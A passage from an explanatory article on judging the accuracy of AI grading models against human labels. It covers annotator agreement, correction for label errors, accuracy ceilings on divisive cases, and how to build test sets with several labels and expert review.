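| One labeller | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| Majority of three | 87.8% | 97.2% |
| True label | 90.0% | 100% |

The judge in the middle column is exactly as accurate as a labeller, and it matches the labellers' majority 87.8% of the time. If the developer compared that figure with the labellers' 82% agreement with one another, the judge would look about six points better than the labellers. If she compared it with the 91% rate at which a labeller matches a majority that includes the labeller's own vote, the judge would look about three points worse.

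A judge can agree much more closely with the majority of annotators than with any one of them. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators and a model judge scored 168 images. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each annotator and 0.73 with their majority, while pairs of annotators averaged 0.53. Only the judge's figures with individual annotators are comparable with that average, and by that comparison the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) reports a similar gap in ratings of scientific figures. Its model came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while pairs of raters came that close to each other 71.5% of the time. The paper cautions that such a gap doesn't make the model superhuman.

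A fair comparison leaves out one labeller at a time and scores both that labeller and the judge against the others. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used this method on judgements of which argument is more persuasive. Its judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while pairs of labellers agreed 56.0% of the time. The judge did at least as well as the left-out labeller in 84.1% of comparisons.

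The number of labels also matters when a judge predicts a score instead of a verdict. If single ratings have a reliability of r, meaning the expected correlation between two people's ratings, the highest correlation that a judge can be expected to reach with the average of k ratings is

√(kr/(1 + (k − 1)r))

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138. This limits a model's expected correlation to 0.37 with single ratings and 0.74 with the average ratings for each photograph, which combined 7.4 ratings on average. The model's correlation was 0.125 with single ratings and 0.262 with the averages, so averaging the ratings roughly doubled the correlation without changing the model's predictions.

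### Correcting the score for label errors

When each output has one true label, the developer can estimate a judge's true accuracy, a, from its measured accuracy, M. The judge matches the reference label when both are right or both are wrong. If the labels have an error rate of e and the judge's errors are independent of them,

M = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Solving for a gives

a = (M − e)/(1 − 2e)

A perfect judge scores 1 − e. A judge with the same accuracy as the average labeller scores (1 − e)² + e², the rate at which two labellers agree. Under these assumptions, a judge that scores the human agreement rate is therefore as accurate as its labellers, and a more accurate judge can score higher.

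The Open Proof Corpus of Dekoninck and colleagues contains enough information to try this. Two graders read each of about 500 of its 5,062 proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. This implies a label error rate of about 5.1%, so a perfect judge would score about 94.9%. The next table corrects the scores of two judges on the 292 test proofs, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the 8-billion-parameter model that Dekoninck and colleagues trained on the corpus.

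| Judge | Measured accuracy | Implied true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, majority of five runs | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5, one run | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Trained 8B judge, majority of five runs | 88.1% | 92.4% |
| Trained 8B judge, one run | 83.8% | 87.6% |

If the assumptions hold, about half of GPT-5's apparent mistakes over five runs are label errors. Dekoninck and colleagues describe its 90.8% accuracy as on par with human performance, and the correction supports this, since a typical grader would be right 94.9% of the time. But they compared five runs of the model with one human reading. A single run of GPT-5 scores about one point below the average grader.

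The samples are too small to show whether GPT-5 or the trained judge is better. GPT-5's measured accuracy of 90.8% on 292 test proofs has a 95% margin of error of 3.3 points. The margin on the graders' agreement is 2.6 points, so the label error rate could be from 3.6% to 6.5%. Combining the two margins puts GPT-5's true accuracy between about 91% and 99%, and the trained judge's between about 88% and 97%. The judges' measured scores differ by about eight proofs, which could easily be chance. Several proofs often answer the same problem, so the real margins are probably somewhat wider.

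The label error rate may also differ between the two samples. In the whole corpus, 43% of proofs are valid, compared with 36% in the test set, and graders probably miss flaws more often than they reject sound proofs. About 100 of the proofs that two people graded seem to come from the pilot, which ran before the team had finished its instructions. Agreement in the main round may therefore have been higher than 90.4%, in which case the correction is too large.

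### When the judge repeats the labellers' errors

The correction fails if the judge tends to be wrong on the same outputs as the labels. If both are wrong on a share b of outputs, the earlier formula for disagreement between two labellers gives 1 − M = (1 − a) + e − 2b, and therefore

a = M + e − 2b

This formula doesn't require independent errors, but b can't be determined from a test set with one label per output. The next table shows how much the result depends on b, using the five-run scores and a label error rate of 5.1%.

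| Label errors that the judge repeats | GPT-5's true accuracy | Trained judge's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| As many as chance predicts | 95.4% | 92.4% |
| Half | 90.8% | 88.1% |
| All | 85.7% | 83.0% |

If a judge repeats half of the label errors, its measured accuracy equals its true accuracy. If it repeats more than half, its true accuracy is lower than measured, so the correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

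The trained judge has more opportunity to repeat the graders' errors because it learned from the same graders' verdicts on other proofs. Its skill is partly specific to its training data. It scored 88.1% on the original test set, against 85.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but on 560 proofs from the Putnam, the undergraduate competition, it scored 77.0% against o4-mini's 85.1%. The mathematics also changed between the two sets, so this reversal doesn't show that the judge had learned the graders' mistakes.

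GPT-5 could also share errors with the graders because, after the first several hundred proofs, graders could read o4-mini's summary of possible problems in each proof. If the summary left out a flaw, a grader may have been less likely to find it, and a related model such as GPT-5 may have missed it too. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often graders agreed with o4-mini after the summaries were introduced. This is evidence against a large effect, but with only several hundred earlier proofs, a change of two or three points would have been hard to detect.

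An expert could test the correction by rereading the 27 or so test proofs on which GPT-5 contradicts the label. If the errors are independent, the label should be wrong on about 14 of them and GPT-5 on about 13. If the expert finds the label wrong on only five, then either the graders err less often than the formula implies, or GPT-5 repeats about two thirds of their errors. To find out which, the expert would also have to read a random sample of the 265 proofs on which GPT-5 and the label agree.

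### Outputs that divide careful labellers

On an open case, a judge can only match the verdicts that people give. Suppose 70% of outputs are clear, with 98% of labellers favouring one verdict, and 30% are open, with labellers split 60 to 40. Two labellers would then agree on 96% of the clear outputs (0.98² + 0.02²) and 52% of the open ones (0.6² + 0.4²), or 83% overall.

The best strategy for matching labels is to give the more popular verdict every time.

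| Reference | Highest expected match |
|---|---|
| One label | 87% |
| Majority of three | 89% |
| Majority of five | 90% |
| Majority of 25 | 95% |

The limit rises with the number of annotators voting because a larger group's majority more reliably shows which way opinion leans. The 60% may still be wrong, so a higher score against a larger group is better evidence that the judge can predict opinion than that it can assess validity.

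The accuracy correction would be misleading for these labels. At 83% agreement, it gives an error rate of 9.5% and an expected score of 90.5% for a perfect judge. A judge that reached the real limit of 87% would seem to have a true accuracy of 95%, and the developer might spend money trying to gain the other 5% even though no judge could score higher against these labels.

The agreement rate A does at least put limits on the ceiling. If the labellers of each output are interchangeable, the best possible match with one label lies between

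A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

The upper limit applies when every output divides labellers to the same degree. The ceiling falls to A when labellers are unanimous on some outputs and evenly split on the rest. If 66% of outputs are unanimous and 34% are evenly split, both agreement and the highest expected match are 83%. The hypothesis of Mozetič and colleagues is correct in this one case.

For the Open Proof Corpus, the ceiling is between 90.4% and 94.9%, so GPT-5's 90.8% could be about four points below it or already at it. The coordinator's finding that most disagreements came from overlooked errors doesn't show which is true, because if some flaws are so subtle that half the graders miss them, even a perfect judge will match a single label on those proofs only half the time.

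Estimating the ceiling more precisely requires knowing how annotators would split on each output, which can't be determined from a few labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) defines the lowest possible error for an output as 1 minus the share of its most common label, when the reference is one randomly chosen annotator's label. With three labels per output, using the observed shares underestimates this error. In the example above, it would put the ceiling at 91% instead of 87%, because three labellers of an open output often all agree by chance.

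Inoshita estimated the lowest possible error on the GoEmotions dataset, which has about 3.4 annotators per text. The estimates ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method, so a classifier's accuracy could be at the maximum achievable or far below it. The only conclusion that held in all his checks was that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

Inoshita also splits each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier. If the classifier still clearly beats the ceiling, he takes this as a sign of a problem with the estimate or the data, not as evidence of superhuman performance. A developer who has only three labels per output can't split them well, so she should report a range for the ceiling.

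### Showing that a judge beats the average labeller

Researchers can sometimes show that a judge is more accurate than the average labeller, even without true labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) does this by comparing an upper bound on the labellers' accuracy with a lower bound on the model's.

The upper bound uses the fact that two labellers agree whenever both are right. If one being right makes the other at least as likely to be right, both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. For labellers with equal accuracy, this gives

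labeller accuracy ≤ √A

For the Open Proof Corpus, the figure is √0.904, or 95.1%. The labellers' average accuracy can slightly exceed this figure when some labellers are more accurate than others, so Xu and colleagues also give a stricter version that includes each labeller's perfect agreement with herself.

The lower bound on the model's true accuracy is its agreement with the reference label, usually a majority vote. This bound holds if, when the reference is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to make the same mistake. With two possible verdicts, this means the judge can repeat at most half of the reference's errors, the same threshold as in the table above.

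Xu and colleagues applied the test to published results on SNLI, a set of 10,000 sentence pairs with five labels each. The strict upper bound for the average annotator was 90.4%, and the best model they list matched the reference labels 91.9% of the time. They put the probability that this model beat the average annotator at more than 99.9%. On a smaller set of film-review sentences, a model scored 97.1% against an upper bound of 96.0%, but the probability that it beat the average annotator was only 62%.

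These probabilities allow for sampling error but depend on the assumptions being true. Xu and colleagues checked the assumptions on 100 pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the right answers, and found that they held. But those models had learned from computer-generated pictures rather than annotators' labels, so the check is weak evidence about a judge that has learned its labellers' mistakes. They recommend collecting a small set of true labels wherever possible.

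Outperforming the average labeller is also a modest achievement if most labellers are non-experts who miss subtle flaws, so the developer would still need to compare the judge with an expert.

A test set with one label per output can't be used to certify even a perfect judge if label errors are random. On the Open Proof Corpus, a perfect judge would score 94.9% against single labels, just below the 95.1% upper bound for the graders. The same judge would score 99.3% against the majority of three labels.

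### Building a test set that shows what the judge can do

One label per solution is usually enough to choose between two judges, as Dorner and Hardt showed. To measure a judge's accuracy, though, the developer needs several labels per test solution, even if she uses only one per solution in training. The extra labels make the reference more accurate and let her see which solutions people disagree on. Different people should label the test and training solutions, so that a judge gains less from having learned one group's habits.

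A researcher should measure how well human labellers agree before scoring any judge against their labels. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) makes this a condition for the next version of its test, after its two human labellers reached a kappa of only 0.17. Two leading language models reached 0.60 with each other on the same items. The models' agreement can't replace a human reference, because both may make the same mistakes.

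If agreement is low, the next step is to improve the criterion. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared how 13 language models and three doctoral students classified texts from 14 political science studies. For one task, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the students rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, although two small ones got worse with the longer instructions.

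If the criterion is open to dispute, an evaluator can give each labeller some outputs twice, weeks apart, to see how often they agree with their own earlier labels. Mozetič and colleagues found that low self-agreement was a good sign of an unreliable annotator. Hashimoto, Bernstein and their co-authors estimate self-agreement to separate people's stable opinions from noise before scoring a classifier.

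Results should be broken down by how well the annotators agreed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a model that detects inappropriate agreement by chatbots matched the majority of three annotators on 93.3% of 269 unanimous cases and 78.6% of 28 two-to-one cases. Its overall score of 92.0% mostly reflects the unanimous cases. With so few split cases, the true accuracy on them could be from about 60% to 90%. The annotators also discussed their conflicts before settling on labels, so some of the unanimous cases may have started as disagreements.

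Nakamura and colleagues found a similar gap. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, models matched a student's label 89% of the time when the other two students agreed and 66% of the time when they didn't. They attribute much of this gap to ambiguity in the texts or rules, but difficulty could cause the same pattern. Label errors also partly explain lower scores on split cases. If labellers err independently 10% of the time and the two classes are equally common, a two-to-one majority is right 90% of the time, so even a perfect judge would score only 90% on those cases.

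An expert can find out how much of the gap comes from the judge. Suppose the developer collects three labels on each of 500 new solutions, and the labellers are unanimous on 430. The expert reads all 70 split solutions, the 17 unanimous ones on which the judge contradicts the labellers, and a random 100 of the 413 on which everyone agrees. She reads them in random order, without seeing any verdicts. In the random 100, she finds two flaws that both the labellers and the judge missed, which suggests about eight among all 413.

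| Group | Solutions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers unanimous, judge agrees | 413 | about 405 |
| Labellers unanimous, judge disagrees | 17 | 5 |
| Labellers split, expert settles the case | 60 | 47 |
| Labellers split, case is open | 10 | not scored |

The judge is right on about 457 of the 490 solutions with a single correct verdict, or 93%. It is right on 95% of the unanimous ones and 78% of the split ones. For the ten open cases, the developer can report how closely the judge's probabilities match the votes.

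The least certain number in the table is the estimate of eight shared errors, which is based on only two flaws. That uncertainty alone means the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 89% to 95%. If the expert read 200 of the agreed solutions and found four flaws, the range would narrow to between 91% and 94%. Extra reading time is therefore better spent on solutions where the annotators all agree than on a fourth label for the split ones.

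The developer should also report separately how often the judge accepts invalid solutions and how often it rejects valid ones. Suppose 196 of the 490 solutions are invalid, and 28 of the judge's 33 errors were accepting invalid solutions. Its accuracy is still 93%, but it accepts one in seven invalid solutions.
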